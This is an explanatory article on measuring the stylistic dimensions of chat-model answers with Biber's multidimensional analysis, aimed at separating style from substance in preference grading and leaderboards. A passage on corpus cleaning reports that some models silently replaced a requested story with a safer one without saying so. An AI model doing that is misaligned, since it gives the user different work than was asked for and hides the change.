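# Mapping the stylistic dimensions of post-trained language models to separate style from substance

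## Style, substance and register in the answers of chat models

A chat model is a language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, that developers have trained to answer questions and follow instructions. Chat models differ in what they get right and in how they write. Some write long answers under headings, while others write a few plain sentences. People and other models grade these answers, and the grades help determine which model leads a ranking and which habits further training strengthens. Douglas Biber developed a method for measuring differences in style, called multidimensional analysis, in the 1980s. It comes from corpus linguistics, the study of language through large collections of text, and finds groups of grammatical features whose frequencies rise and fall together across kinds of text. A researcher can use these groups to try to work out how much of a grade comes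 from the way an answer is written and how much from its content.

Take the question of why bread goes stale. One answer might run:

> Bread gets firm as it cools and sits because its starch slowly turns back into crystals. This happens fastest in the fridge, so it's better to keep your loaf on the counter or freeze it. If a slice has gone hard, warming it will soften it for a while.

Another might run:

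> **Why bread goes stale**
> - **Cause:** Staling results from the gradual recrystallization of starch during cooling and storage, producing a firmer texture.
> - **Storage:** Recrystallization is fastest under refrigeration, making room-temperature storage or freezing the better option.
> - **Remedy:** Reheating a hardened slice provides a temporary restoration of softness.

Both versions give the same cause, storage advice and remedy, in about fifty words each. The bulleted one looks more like the output of a current chat model. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training such models, Lambert (2025) notes their heavy use of Markdown, the plain-text notation for headings, bold type and lists.

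If a grader prefers the bulleted answer, the reason must be how it is written, because the two answers are equally accurate and complete. Lambert thinks that users who judge quickly tend to see a longer answer as more thorough or trustworthy. These two answers are about the same length, so only layout and wording could create that impression here, and it would take an experiment to find out whether they do.

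Style and substance are harder to separate in real pairs of answers. Lambert prints two answers to the question of what reinforcement learning from human feedback is, both from the open Tülu 3 family of models. The model trained only on example answers wrote four paragraphs of prose. The model also trained on people's preferences wrote a much longer answer with numbered points, bold labels, and separate lists of applications and challenges, even though its training method included a control on length. Lambert judges the information similar, but only the longer answer mentions inverse reinforcement learning. A grader who chose that answer might have preferred its layout or the extra point, and no one could tell which from the vote alone.

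The worry for alignment is that a developer can raise a model's scores by changing its style while its honesty and safety remain unchanged.

### Register, genre and style

In *Register, Genre, and Style*, the linguists Biber and Conrad treat the three terms of their title as three ways of looking at the same texts. A register is a variety of language tied to a situation of use. To study one, an analyst describes the situation, counts the words and structures that occur throughout the texts, and then uses the situation to explain the counts. Friends walking to a restaurant talk to each other about their own lives and whatever is in front of them, so their talk is full of "I", "you" and questions. These features are scarce in news because a reporter addresses no particular reader and leaves personal feelings out. Very few registers have a feature that no other register shares, and conversation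 differs from news in its proportions, with more pronouns and fewer nouns.

For Biber and Conrad, genre concerns the conventional structure of a whole text. A genre feature may occur only once, like the greeting that opens a letter. Style features, like register features, occur throughout a text, but they reflect the aesthetic preferences of an author or a period rather than serving a particular function.

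A chat model's answer can show register, genre and style at once. The "you" in the plain bread answer belongs to register, because the reply addresses the person who asked for help. A stock closing offer of further help would belong to genre. Frequent use of the word "tapestry" in business emails would be style in the strict sense.

Evaluation needs a wider definition of style than the strict one, because a grader reacts to the whole page. Here, **style** is how an answer is written, including its grammar, wording, tone, length and formatting. **Substance** is what the answer says or does, including whether it is correct, complete, honest and safe. **Register** keeps the meaning that Biber and Conrad give it. Precision matters here because computational research has used the term loosely. *Computational Register Analysis and Synthesis* (Argamon, 2019) found that researchers in the field often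 use "register", "genre" and "text type" interchangeably, and adopted Biber and Conrad's definition in response.

The drawback of the wider sense is that it covers more than decoration. Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* that a text with correct content can still read as unnatural, and may fail at its purpose, because its grammar does not fit the register. Examples meant to isolate style also tend to differ in substance. Lambert contrasts a blunt and a warm reply to someone panicking about a presentation. The blunt reply recommends several practice runs and some sleep, while the warm one recommends a single run and choosing the one or two points that the audience should remember. A reader who prefers the warm reply may simply think its advice is better.

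### How graders' preferences enter a model

Developers begin with a base model, which has learned only to predict text. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, notes that such a model reproduces the patterns of its training data indiscriminately. In an example from Lambert, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base was given the start of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. It supplied George W. Bush, then continued with Jeb Bush, a law on internet gambling and a convention on plant varieties. Tülu 3 405B, a chat model, named George W. Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped.

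Post-training turns a base model into a chat model. Lambert divides it into instruction tuning, in which the model learns from example answers; preference tuning, which Lambert describes as largely about style and preferences that are hard to quantify; and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. This general scheme is still current. Anthropic describes Claude Sonnet 5.5 as a pretrained model that went through substantial post-training to become an effective assistant.

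Preference tuning needs preference data, which people produce by comparing answers to the same prompt and marking which is better. Developers use those choices to train a reward model, usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns a prompt and an answer into a single number. The chat model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Any preference these people have, including a taste for bullet points, can therefore pass through the reward model into the chat model.

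An LLM judge is a language model used to score an answer or choose the better of two. It is cheaper than a panel of people, and automatic leaderboards such as AlpacaEval depend on it. Lambert reports that preference tuning produced massive gains on these leaderboards without proportionate gains on Arena, a public site where visitors vote between pairs of answers. AlpacaEval and another benchmark, WildBench, have since added corrections for length. The team behind the open model Olmo 3 passed over the versions that LLM judges scored highest and chose one with better results in mathematics, coding and reasoning.

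*Rufus-Air* (2026), a recent training recipe, applies the same caution in post-training. It trained a model against an open reward model and added a linear length penalty, a deduction proportional to the length of the answer. It had examined Arena votes as a source of prompts and found that those data had by far the longest answers, and that the reward model gave high scores to both answers in each pair, including the losing one. It also found that the reward model could not reliably detect whether an answer met complex constraints. When a grader cannot assess substance, style presumably has more influence on the score.

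### One number for each answer

Most reward models, and many leaderboards, rest on the Bradley–Terry model, which turns wins and losses between pairs into ratings. Each item $i$ has a strength $p_i > 0$, and the probability that a judge prefers $i$ to $j$ is $i$'s share of their combined strength. It is usual to write each strength as $p_i = e^{r_i}$, so that the rating $r_i$ can be any number, positive or negative:

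$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j} = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i} + e^{r_j}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}}$$

If the bulleted bread answer has strength 3 and the plain one has strength 1, the model predicts that the bulleted answer wins $3/(3+1)$, or 75%, of comparisons. Their ratings are $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$ and $\ln 1 = 0$, and the difference of 1.10 gives the same 75%. Adding 5 to both ratings would not change the prediction, because the formula uses only their difference.

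To train a reward model, developers work backwards from people's choices to ratings that make those choices likely. They do this by minimising the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to each choice. If a person chose the bulleted answer and the reward model rates it 1.10 higher than the other answer, the loss is $-\ln 0.75 \approx 0.29$. If the reward model rates it 1.10 lower, the loss is $-\ln 0.25 \approx 1.39$, and training pushes the ratings towards the person's choice. Leaderboards use the same formula to rate whole models.

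The equation has no term for style, so a gap of 1.10 can come from better facts or from better formatting, and the rating doesn't show which. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang illustrate the problem with two imagined models, one accurate but terse, the other less accurate but long, flowery and nicely formatted. There is no single answer to which is better, yet the ratings will rank them. When Li and colleagues added measures of length and formatting to the equation in 2024, several well-known models changed places in the ranking.

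### Why single habits are a weak measure

Measuring style requires first deciding what to count. The obvious candidates are habits that readers complain about, such as the em dash. In *The Last Fingerprint*, Freeburg (2026) asked twelve chat models for essays of about 1,000 words on everyday topics and counted the dashes. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 used 10.6 per 1,000 words, and Meta's Llama models used none. Eight published essays by people had between 0.33 and 17.12 per 1,000 words, a range that includes every model except the Llamas. The count is therefore weak evidence of whether a text is typical of machines or of people.

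A model's dash rate can also change easily. OpenAI's later GPT-5.4 used only 1.4 dashes per 1,000 words. Claude Opus 4.6's rate fell from 9.1 to 0.2 when Freeburg asked for flowing prose without Markdown, an instruction that did not mention dashes. GPT-4.1's rate barely changed under the same instruction. Freeburg interprets the dash as a signature of each company's post-training. That may well be right, but identifying which model wrote a text is different from describing how the model writes.

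The frequency of words that chat models favour also changes over time and differs between models. Geng and Trotta (2025), in *Human-LLM Coevolution*, found that "delve" became markedly less common in abstracts on the preprint server arXiv soon after people pointed it out, in early 2024, as a word that ChatGPT overused. The use of "significant", which ChatGPT also favours but which people notice less, kept rising. Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs write like humans?*, found that GPT-4o used "camaraderie" at 162 times the human rate, while the most overused word of the chat version of Llama 3 70B was "unease". The most overused word of one of the base models was "Deborah", largely because a single text repeated the name 308 times.

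These problems are worse in short answers. At the average rate in Freeburg's human essays, 3.23 dashes per 1,000 words, fifty-word answers would average about 0.16 dashes. In practice each one has either none or one, and a single dash gives it a rate of 20 per 1,000.

The alternative is to look for features that vary together. Biber took this idea partly from sociolinguistics. In *Multi-Dimensional analysis*, Biber (2014) recounts that Brown and Fraser warned in 1979 that isolated markers mislead unless the analyst also looks at how sets of markers vary together. Biber used statistics to find these sets, which others had identified by intuition. The six dimensions he derived in 1988 are still used, for instance in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025). Even research on favourite words now looks at which ones occur together. *How much are LLMs changing the language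 of academic papers after ChatGPT?* (2025) counts how often such words appear in the same paper, and finds that "underscore" has the strongest ties to the others.

The bread answers illustrate two such sets of features. The plain one has "you", "your", a contraction and a run of short clauses, which tend to occur together because they all suit one person talking to another. The bulleted one has nouns built from verbs or adjectives, such as "recrystallization", "refrigeration" and "restoration", and clauses built on "-ing" verbs, such as "producing" and "making". Reinhart and colleagues found that chat models use both features well above human rates, while the base versions of Llama 3 stayed much closer to human writing. Without "restoration", the bulleted answer would still be recognisably the same kind of prose. Measuring a group of features is useful in practice because no single edit or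 instruction to the model removes the whole group. It also reduces statistical error. If ten features respond equally to one underlying tendency and each count has its own independent error, averaging them divides the error by $\sqrt{10}$, a reduction of about two thirds. Real features share some of their error, so the gain in practice is smaller.

Biber's features are grammatical and lexical, so they do not include bold type or bullet points. A study of graders therefore needs to count formatting as well as measure the dimensions. Averaging over many features can also hide a single habit that a particular reader cannot stand.

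Whether this helps with evaluation depends on three questions. The first is whether the dimensions Biber found in texts by people, decades before chat models existed, also describe how chat models differ from people and from one another. The second is whether those dimensions explain what evaluators prefer, or whether voters and judges are responding to length and layout, and grammar only correlates with these. The third is whether adjusting for a dimension that predicts preferences makes an evaluation more accurate. It could easily make it less accurate, because clear explanations and correct ones often come from the same model, so removing credit for clarity may also remove some credit for correctness.

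## Collecting comparable texts and counting their features

If a chat model uses nouns like "restoration" twice as often as people do, the difference may come from the model's habits or from how the texts were collected and counted. The prompt may have asked for a formal explanation while the human texts were blog posts, or the counting program may have misread one set of texts more than the other. A researcher can attribute the difference to the model only after getting it to write in much the same situation as the people and preparing and counting both sets of texts in the same way.

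### Choosing a prompt

One way to match the situation is to give a model the start of a human text and ask it to continue. Reinhart and colleagues did this with two collections of 12,000 English texts. The Human-AI Parallel English corpus (HAP-E) contains academic writing, news, fiction, speech, blogs and scripts. The COCA AI Parallel corpus (CAP), which they used to check the results from HAP-E, takes its texts from eight registers of the Corpus of Contemporary American English. The researchers took two consecutive chunks of about 500 words from each text. They gave the first chunk to six models, asked for 500 more words in the same style, tone and diction, and compared the models' continuations with the second chunk.

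Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *AI Brown and AI Koditex*, built a similar pair of corpora from thirteen models. AI Brown starts from BE21, a collection of 500 samples of British English from many genres, and AI Koditex from 676 Czech texts. The researchers gave the models the first 500 words of each text, which in English left about 1,500 words of human writing for comparison. Base models continued the text. Chat models tended to summarise the passage, analyse it or answer questions in it, so the researchers added a system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the user's text. They used it to request at least five thousand words in the same manner and style, which did not have to be factually accurate.

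Nieth and colleagues call this design explicit register conditioning, because the prompt contains the linguistic patterns of the register and the model only has to continue them. They argue that it mainly tests what a model learned in pretraining. The test is lenient, because a chat model that stays close to human style with 500 words of it in the prompt may still write quite differently when somebody asks it a question. If a model departs from human style even with that text in the prompt, its own stylistic tendencies must be strong. The main advantage of continuation is that base models can do it too, so researchers can compare a model before and after post-training.

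In implicit register conditioning, the prompt describes a situation and the model has to infer the register. Nieth and colleagues used recorded conversations, introductions to computational linguistics papers, wikiHow articles, stories from a Reddit forum and BBC news reports. They turned the information attached to each human text into a prompt. Prompts for conversations included the speakers' ages, jobs and relationship, the place and the topics. Prompts for news reports gave a one-sentence summary and allowed the model to invent names and facts. Seven open chat models then wrote a counterpart to each of 600 texts per register.

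Here the study partly measures the effect of the description itself. The model is writing a script, while people at dinner are simply talking, so some of the difference between them may be the ordinary difference between speech and written dialogue. Nieth and colleagues did check the wording by writing four more versions of the conversation prompt. The distances from human language changed, but the ranking of the models stayed the same. They also tried adding up to three human examples to the prompt, and still classed this as implicit conditioning because the examples came from other situations. That distinction is weak, since three examples show a register about as plainly as an opening paragraph does.

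Chat models mostly answer requests, which neither design captures. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) studied answers to real requests, using 137,293 votes on Compar:IA, a French government site where visitors compare two anonymous models. These are the texts that graders see. But nobody wrote human answers to the same requests, so the data can show how models differ from one another but not from people. The models also received different requests, and in 19% of the votes the user had picked the pair of models. Comparing the two answers within each vote removes most of this problem. Giving every model the same sample of real requests would remove it entirely, but those answers would have no votes.

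### The human baseline

*Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* measured how human texts change as they go on by comparing the opening of each BE21 text with the rest of it. Biber's first dimension runs from involved language, such as conversation, to informational language, such as reports. The later parts scored 1.5 points lower on this dimension on average, so the human writing became more informational. Comparing a model's continuation with the later human part, rather than the opening, avoids attributing this change to the model.

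The benchmark also uses the drift as a unit of measurement. Let $v_{h1}$ and $v_{h2}$ be the scores of the two human parts on some dimension, and $v_m$ the score of the model's continuation. The model's result on that dimension is

$$b = \frac{\text{mean}(v_{h2} - v_m)}{\text{SE}(v_{h2} - v_{h1})}$$

The numerator is the average gap between human and model, and the denominator is the standard error of the average gap between the two human parts, which the researchers estimated by resampling. $b$ is easy to misread because the standard error shrinks as the sample grows. With 500 texts, it is $1/\sqrt{500}$, or about 1/22, of the standard deviation of the individual gaps between the human parts. A result of 22 therefore means that the average gap between human and model is only one of those standard deviations. Four times as many texts would roughly double every result even if the models stayed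 the same.

Nieth and colleagues had no second halves to compare, so they estimated how far apart two sets of human texts from the same register usually are. Their measure, the maximum mean discrepancy, adds the average similarity of texts within each set and subtracts twice the average similarity across the sets. It is close to zero when the two sets have the same mixture of features. They repeatedly drew two separate human sets and took the range that held 95% of the distances. With 600 texts in each set, the upper limit of this range was about 0.0025, so any model further than that from the human texts differs by more than sampling error. This baseline includes differences in author and topic, which the two-part comparison holds constant.

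Either baseline needs texts written by people. Nieth and colleagues used only data from before ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022, and BE21 also predates ChatGPT. The models may have seen BE21 in training, but the benchmark's researchers found no continuation that reproduced the original.

### Length, hidden reasoning and markdown

Biber's counts need fairly long texts. Nieth and colleagues put the minimum at about 400 words and cut every text, human or not, at the first sentence end after that, with a limit of 440 words. Even at this length, a feature that occurs twice per 1,000 words will be missing from about 45% of texts if its occurrences are independent. Many chat answers are far shorter. A researcher can pool several answers from one model, but the pooled counts cannot explain a vote on a single answer. The drawback of cutting long answers is that it removes the closing offer of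 further help.

The type-token ratio, the number of different words divided by the total number of words, is especially sensitive to length. It falls as a text gets longer because words start to repeat. A moving-average version avoids this by averaging the ratio across a sliding window of fixed size. Zilinskas and colleagues used a 50-word window and found that this measure predicts votes. The R package pseudobibeR, which counts Biber's features, uses the moving average by default. But according to its source code, *R/parse_functions.R*, it switches to the plain ratio for the whole corpus if any text has fewer than 200 words. A single short refusal can therefore make the results largely reflect text length instead of vocabulary.

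Many current models write out reasoning before the answer, and a grader usually doesn't see it. Nieth and colleagues switched off the thinking mode of the Qwen 3 models. Zilinskas and colleagues ignored reasoning that the site had stored separately and deleted any between thinking markers in the answer. Reasoning without markers could still have remained in the text. Zilinskas and colleagues also left out everything written after the vote, since 11% of the conversations had continued past that point.

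It is sensible to count Markdown formatting before stripping it, because the grammatical counts need plain prose. Zilinskas and colleagues counted headings, list items, bold passages, code blocks and emoji by searching for their symbols in the original text. Crude stripping, however, distorts the grammatical counts. Nieth and colleagues replaced all line breaks with spaces, which does little harm to a news report but would join the heading and first bullet of the bulleted bread answer into one odd sentence. It would be safer to add a full stop after each heading and list item that lacks one when removing the symbols.

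### Biber's features

Researchers who use Biber's 1988 set work with 66 or 67 features. Brown and Reinhart (2024), in *Aggregate Counts of Linguistic Features*, the manual for pseudobibeR, document 67 in sixteen families:

| Family | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Tense and aspect | 3 | past tense, present tense, "have written" |
| Place and time adverbials | 2 | "outdoors", "soon" |
| Pronouns and pro-verbs | 7 | "I", "you", "it", "someone" |
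| Questions | 1 | "When are you leaving?" |
| Noun forms | 3 | nominalisations ("abandonment"), gerunds, other nouns |
| Passives | 2 | "was done", "was done by Steve" |
| Stative forms | 2 | "be" as a main verb, "there is" |
| Subordination | 18 | "I said that he went", "the dog that bit me", "because", "if" |
| Prepositions, adjectives, adverbs | 4 | "the big horse", "the horse is big" |
| Vocabulary measures | 2 | type-token ratio, average word length |
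| Lexical classes | 7 | "however", "barely", "extremely", "something like" |
| Modal verbs | 3 | "might", "must", "will" |
| Special verb classes | 4 | "declare", "believe", "insist", "seem" |
| Reduced and dispreferred forms | 5 | contractions, "I think he went", split infinitives |
| Coordination | 2 | "and" between two nouns or two clauses |
| Negation | 2 | "no answer is", "that isn't" |

Except for the two vocabulary measures, each value is a rate per 1,000 words. This makes long and short texts comparable, but a text with few verbs has a low rate of past tense even if every verb in it is in the past. Le Foll and Shakir, in *The Multi-Feature Tagger of English (MFTE)*, offer the option of counting tenses as a percentage of finite verbs instead.

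### The programs that count them

Biber's own tagger, the program that labels the words and constructions, is not publicly available. Andrea Nini rebuilt the 1988 version from Biber's published description as the Multidimensional Analysis Tagger, or MAT, which the stylistic benchmark used. pseudobibeR and its Python counterpart, *pybiber*, search the output of general-purpose grammatical parsers for Biber's patterns. Nieth and colleagues used pybiber. *Neurobiber* (2025) is a neural network trained to predict 96 such features up to 56 times faster than existing open-source systems. That speed is useful for a collection as large as an arena's, although nobody can trace a wrong prediction to a faulty rule.

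All of these make mistakes, and overall accuracy hides them. Le Foll and Shakir note that taggers typically get slightly over 97% of words right, partly because words such as "the" are easy to tag, but label only 50–57% of sentences without an error. These figures are consistent, since a tagger with 97% accuracy per word would tag a twenty-word sentence correctly about 54% of the time ($0.97^{20} \approx 0.54$) if its errors were independent. Accuracy also varies by feature and by register. Le Foll and Shakir cite a test of Biber's tagger on research articles in which accuracy for some features was well below 90% before correction, and another on legal statutes in which it did badly on many features. They also mention a comparison in which three taggers disagreed enough on four features to change a study's conclusions.

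For this reason Nieth and colleagues ran the same parser on everything, even though their conversation corpus already had grammatical labels. Using one parser doesn't cancel every error. Taggers often misread "er" and "mm" as nouns, which inflates the noun count for human conversation but not for model-written dialogue that leaves such sounds out. "Like" and "so" are also hard to classify in conversation, and MFTE gives each its own category.

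Feature labels also need checking. Reinhart and colleagues mention "that" clauses as subjects, which would normally mean sentences like "That he left surprised me", but no feature in the set counts those. The closest feature counts relative clauses like the one in "the dog that bit me", where "that" is the subject of "bit".

### What the 1988 set leaves out

An analysis of chat answers needs to count headings, bold type, lists, code blocks and emoji as well as grammatical features. The pattern Zilinskas and colleagues used for bold type counts passages, not words, so a single bold word counts as much as a bold paragraph. MFTE adds several features that suit chat, including emoji, web addresses, politeness markers, imperatives and yes/no questions. Counting imperatives is useful because many answers consist of instructions.

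None of these tools has a category for praise of the user ("Great question!"), a preamble ("Certainly! Here is...") or an offer of further help. Searching for stock phrases would miss new wordings, and the phrases differ between models. Human coders or a language model could label the opening and closing sentences instead, and researchers could check how often two labellers agree.

### Counting five features by hand

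Take this invented answer to a question about a kettle:

Limescale is a harmless deposit left by hard water. To remove it, you can fill your kettle with equal amounts of water and vinegar, boil the solution, and then rinse the kettle twice to prevent contamination. If the smell remains, you can repeat the treatment.

It has 49 words, but pseudobibeR would divide by 50 because the parser splits "doesn't" in two. The program leaves punctuation and numerals out of this total. Each match therefore adds 20 to a feature's rate per 1,000.

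| Feature | Matches | Count | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-person pronouns | "your", "you", "your" | 3 | 60 |
| Contractions | "doesn't" | 1 | 20 |
| Predictive modals | "would" | 1 | 20 |
| Nominalisations | "contamination", "treatment"; by suffix also "question", "solution" | 2 or 4 | 40 or 80 |
| Sentence relatives | "which", by the program's rule | 0 or 1 | 0 or 20 |

The last two rows depend on how the program identifies features. It counts nouns ending in "-tion", "-ment", "-ness" or "-ity" as nominalisations, excluding those on a list of exceptions. "Question" and "solution" fit the pattern, though here they name a request and a liquid, and the rate doubles unless the list contains them. A sentence relative should comment on a whole clause, as in "Bob likes fried mangoes, which is disgusting". The program accepts any "which" after a punctuation mark, so it would count the "which"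 here even though it only describes the deposit.

"Would" is a correct match, but here it makes an offer rather than a prediction. The opening compliment and closing offer also affect the other rates. Without them, the answer has 39 counted words and one second-person pronoun, and the second-person rate falls from 60 to about 26. Stock phrases can make a short answer look conversational even when its advice is fairly impersonal. The formatting count for this answer is one bold passage and no headings, lists or emoji.

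### How mistakes show

Failed answers tend to be similar, so they often cluster together when plotted. In the benchmark's plot comparing the chat version of Llama 3.1 405B with its base version, the texts on which the chat version had failed sat close together, at around −30 on the first dimension and 7.5 on the fourth. Human texts of different genres would not all fall there. Very short texts are another sign of failure. Milička and colleagues recorded refusals in fewer than 2% of cases with their own short system prompt, but in about 7% when they gave GPT-3.5 Turbo the long system prompt from ChatGPT. Many of the resulting texts were under 100 words.

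A single repetitive text can top a table of feature counts, as with the base model that wrote "Deborah" 308 times. In AI Koditex, Gemini 1.5 Pro repeated the Czech word for "against" so often in one text that "against against against against" became one of the ten most frequent four-word sequences in a corpus of more than 20 million words. The risk of repetition was greatest at temperature 0, where a model always picks the most likely next word. At temperature 1, models were more likely to drift off topic. A simple check is to calculate the share of each feature's total that comes from the text contributing most to it.

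Preambles distort the feature counts of each text less, but they occur in many texts. The chat versions of Llama 3 sometimes began with "Here is the continuation of the text", and the smaller one used "continuation" at 52 times the human rate. The word would also be counted as a nominalisation because it ends in "-tion".

Deleting the failures can also bias a corpus. HAP-E kept only the texts for which all six models gave a usable answer, and shrank from 12,000 to 8,290, while CAP shrank to 9,615. If the models failed independently, a failure rate of about 6% each would account for HAP-E's loss. The deleted texts may well be disproportionately violent or sexual, which would make the remaining human texts tamer than the original set.

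Milička and colleagues published both the raw and the cleaned versions of their corpora so that others could clean the texts differently. They removed refusals and preambles from the cleaned version but kept cases in which a model replaced the requested story with a safer one without saying so, reasoning that this is how the model behaves after post-training. These cases complicate a study of style because a change of subject also changes vocabulary and grammar, and feature counts cannot separate those changes from the model's usual style.

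## Finding the dimensions by factor analysis

Counting produces a table with a row for each text and a column for each of Biber's 67 features. Many of the columns are correlated. A text with many contractions, for example, usually has many uses of "you" and few nouns. Factor analysis looks for a small number of hidden variables, called factors, that could account for these correlations. Biber's 1988 analysis of British speech and writing produced seven. A factor becomes a dimension once someone works out what its features have in common.

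### From counts to factors

Raw rates are hard to compare, because a text may have 200 nouns per 1,000 words and only one or two discourse particles such as "well". The researcher therefore standardises each feature. If $x_{ij}$ is the rate of feature $j$ in text $i$, and $\mu_j$ and $\sigma_j$ are the feature's mean and standard deviation in a reference collection, then

$$z_{ij} = \frac{x_{ij} - \mu_j}{\sigma_j}$$

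A value of 1 means the text is one standard deviation above average on that feature. Standardising gives every feature equal weight, as the University of Bamberg's *Dimension scores* explains.

The next step is to correlate every feature with every other across the $n$ texts. With 67 features there are 2,211 pairs, and each correlation is the average product of two standardised values:

$$r_{jk} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} z_{ij}\, z_{ik}$$

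A feature that varies independently of the others can't help define a group. The software described in CMU TextStat's *Introduction to the mda.biber R package* therefore drops any feature that doesn't have a correlation of at least 0.20 with another feature.

Factor analysis then treats each standardised count as a mixture of a few factors plus a remainder that belongs to the feature alone:

$$z_{ij} = \lambda_{j1} f_{i1} + \lambda_{j2} f_{i2} + \dots + \lambda_{jm} f_{im} + e_{ij}$$

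Here $f_{i1}$ is text $i$'s position on the first factor, and $\lambda_{j1}$ is the loading of feature $j$, which measures how strongly the feature is associated with that factor. The University of Bamberg's *Dimensions of English* lists Biber's loadings on the first factor as 0.96 for private verbs (verbs of thought such as "believe"), 0.90 for contractions and −0.80 for nouns. If this were the only factor, private verbs and contractions would correlate at $0.96 \times 0.90 \approx 0.86$, and contractions and nouns at $0.90 \times (-0.80) = -0.72$. The software works backwards from the correlations, searching for loadings that reproduce them.

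More factors always reproduce the correlations better, so the researcher has to decide where to stop. The usual aid is a scree plot, which shows how much variance each successive factor accounts for. The researcher keeps the factors before the curve flattens. Brown's *mda.biber* (2024) includes a function for drawing the plot. In *ChatGPT-generated texts show authorship traits that identify them as non-human*, Dentella, Huang and colleagues (2025) kept three factors because these covered about half the variance and a fourth added little. Two people can easily disagree about where a curve flattens. Parallel analysis is stricter. It shuffles each column of the table to make the features unrelated, reruns the calculation many times, and keeps only factors that account for more variance than the shuffled data produce.

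Infinitely many sets of loadings reproduce the same correlations equally well, much as a map stays correct whichever way its grid lines run. Rotation picks a set that is easy to read, in which each feature loads heavily on one factor and lightly on the rest. Multidimensional analysis uses a rotation called promax, which allows the factors to correlate with one another. In matrix form the fitted model is

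$$R \approx \Lambda \Phi \Lambda^{\top} + \Psi$$

where $R$ holds the correlations between features, $\Lambda$ the loadings, $\Phi$ the correlations between factors and $\Psi$ the variance peculiar to each feature. Allowing correlated factors makes sense for language, since a situation that encourages one kind of writing often discourages another. But it does mean that the dimensions owe something to the choice of rotation as well as to the texts.

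Researchers then discard small loadings. The conventional cut-off is an absolute value of 0.35, which is lenient, since a feature with that loading shares only about 12% of its variance with the factor ($0.35^2 \approx 0.12$). If a feature meets the cut-off on several factors, researchers assign it only to the one where its absolute loading is largest. Adverbs, for example, load at 0.42 on Biber's first factor and −0.46 on the third, so they are assigned to the third.

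### Scoring one answer

To compute a dimension score, add the standardised values of the features with positive loadings, $P$, and subtract those of the features with negative loadings, $N$:

$$D_i = \sum_{j \in P} z_{ij} - \sum_{j \in N} z_{ij}$$

Under the standard rule, the loadings determine only which features count toward a score and with which sign, so a feature that loads at 0.43 counts as much as one that loads at 0.96. Nieth and colleagues, however, describe the scores as combinations weighted by Biber's published loadings.

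Biber's first dimension has 23 positive features and five negative ones. Suppose a chat model writes a 500-word answer about preparing for a job interview. All the numbers in this table are invented, including the reference values. Rates are per 1,000 words, and word length is in letters.

| Feature | Answer | Reference mean | Reference standard deviation | $z$ | Effect on score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
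| Private verbs | 12 | 18 | 10 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| Contractions | 18 | 14 | 20 | 0.2 | +0.2 |
| Present-tense verbs | 90 | 78 | 30 | 0.4 | +0.4 |
| Second-person pronouns | 38 | 10 | 14 | 2.0 | +2.0 |
| First-person pronouns | 2 | 27 | 25 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| The other 18 positive features, summed | | | | −2.9 | −2.9 |
| Nouns | 240 | 180 | 40 | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| Average word length | 4.9 | 4.5 | 0.4 | 1.0 | −1.0 |
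| Attributive adjectives | 76 | 60 | 20 | 0.8 | −0.8 |
| Prepositions and type-token ratio, summed | | | | 0.5 | −0.5 |

The positive features add up to −1.9 and the negative ones to 3.8, so the score is $-1.9 - 3.8 = -5.7$. If the reference values were Biber's own, the answer would fall between broadcasts and science fiction. On this scale, face-to-face conversation scores about 35 and academic prose about −15.

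The answer uses "you" nearly four times as often as the reference texts, yet it still scores as informational (−5.7). A reader who saw only the score couldn't tell this mixture from a text that was slightly informational on every feature. The difference could matter a lot in a study of voters or judges, because a person may respond to the "you" and never notice the nouns. The features behind a score are therefore worth reporting along with it.

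### Biber's six dimensions

The analyst has to name each dimension. *Textual dimensions in speech and writing* (2012), a chapter of Biber's 1988 study, bases the names on the assumption that features often found together share a communicative function. The analyst proposes a function, averages the scores of each register, and reads texts from both ends of the dimension to check the proposal. On the third dimension, for instance, the University of Bamberg contrasts an official report on dental examinations with a football commentary. The report identifies people explicitly, with phrases like "321 of whom were approved", while the commentary has "just below us here", which makes sense only to someone who knows where the speaker is sitting.

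| Dimension | Features that raise the score | Features that lower it | Registers at the poles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Involved versus informational production | Private verbs, omitted "that", contractions, present tense, "you", and 18 others | Nouns, long words, prepositions, varied vocabulary, attributive adjectives | High: telephone conversation. Low: official documents |
| 2. Narrative versus non-narrative concerns | Past tense, third-person pronouns, perfect aspect, public verbs ("say"), "no" as in "no answer", "-ing" clauses | None | High: romance fiction. Low: broadcasts |
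| 3. Explicit versus situation-dependent reference | Relative clauses with "who" or "which", "in which" and similar, nouns or adjectives joined by "and", nominalisations | Adverbials of time and place, other adverbs | High: official documents. Low: broadcasts |
| 4. Overt expression of persuasion | Infinitives, "will" and "would", suasive verbs ("insist"), "if" clauses, "must" and "should", split auxiliaries | None | High: professional letters. Low: broadcasts |
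| 5. Abstract versus non-abstract information | Linking words such as "however", passives, clauses built on past participles, some adverbial subordinators | None | High: academic prose. Low: telephone conversation |
| 6. On-line informational elaboration | "That" clauses after verbs and adjectives, "that" relative clauses, demonstratives | None | High: prepared and spontaneous speeches |

"On-line" here means produced in real time. The seventh factor has only "seem" and "appear" above the cut-off as features of its own, and researchers often leave it out. The direction of a scale can also differ between studies, which matters when comparing their results. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* lists situation-dependent reference as the positive pole of the third dimension, whereas in Biber's analysis it is the negative pole.

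Chat models make heavy use of nominalisations and "-ing" clauses. Nominalisations load on the third dimension (0.36) and "-ing" clauses on the second (0.39), although both seem typical of the dense informational prose associated with the first. A model that ends its sentences with phrases like "producing a firmer texture" therefore scores as more narrative even when it tells no story. This may partly explain why most of the models that Nieth and colleagues tested scored as more narrative than people did in academic introductions.

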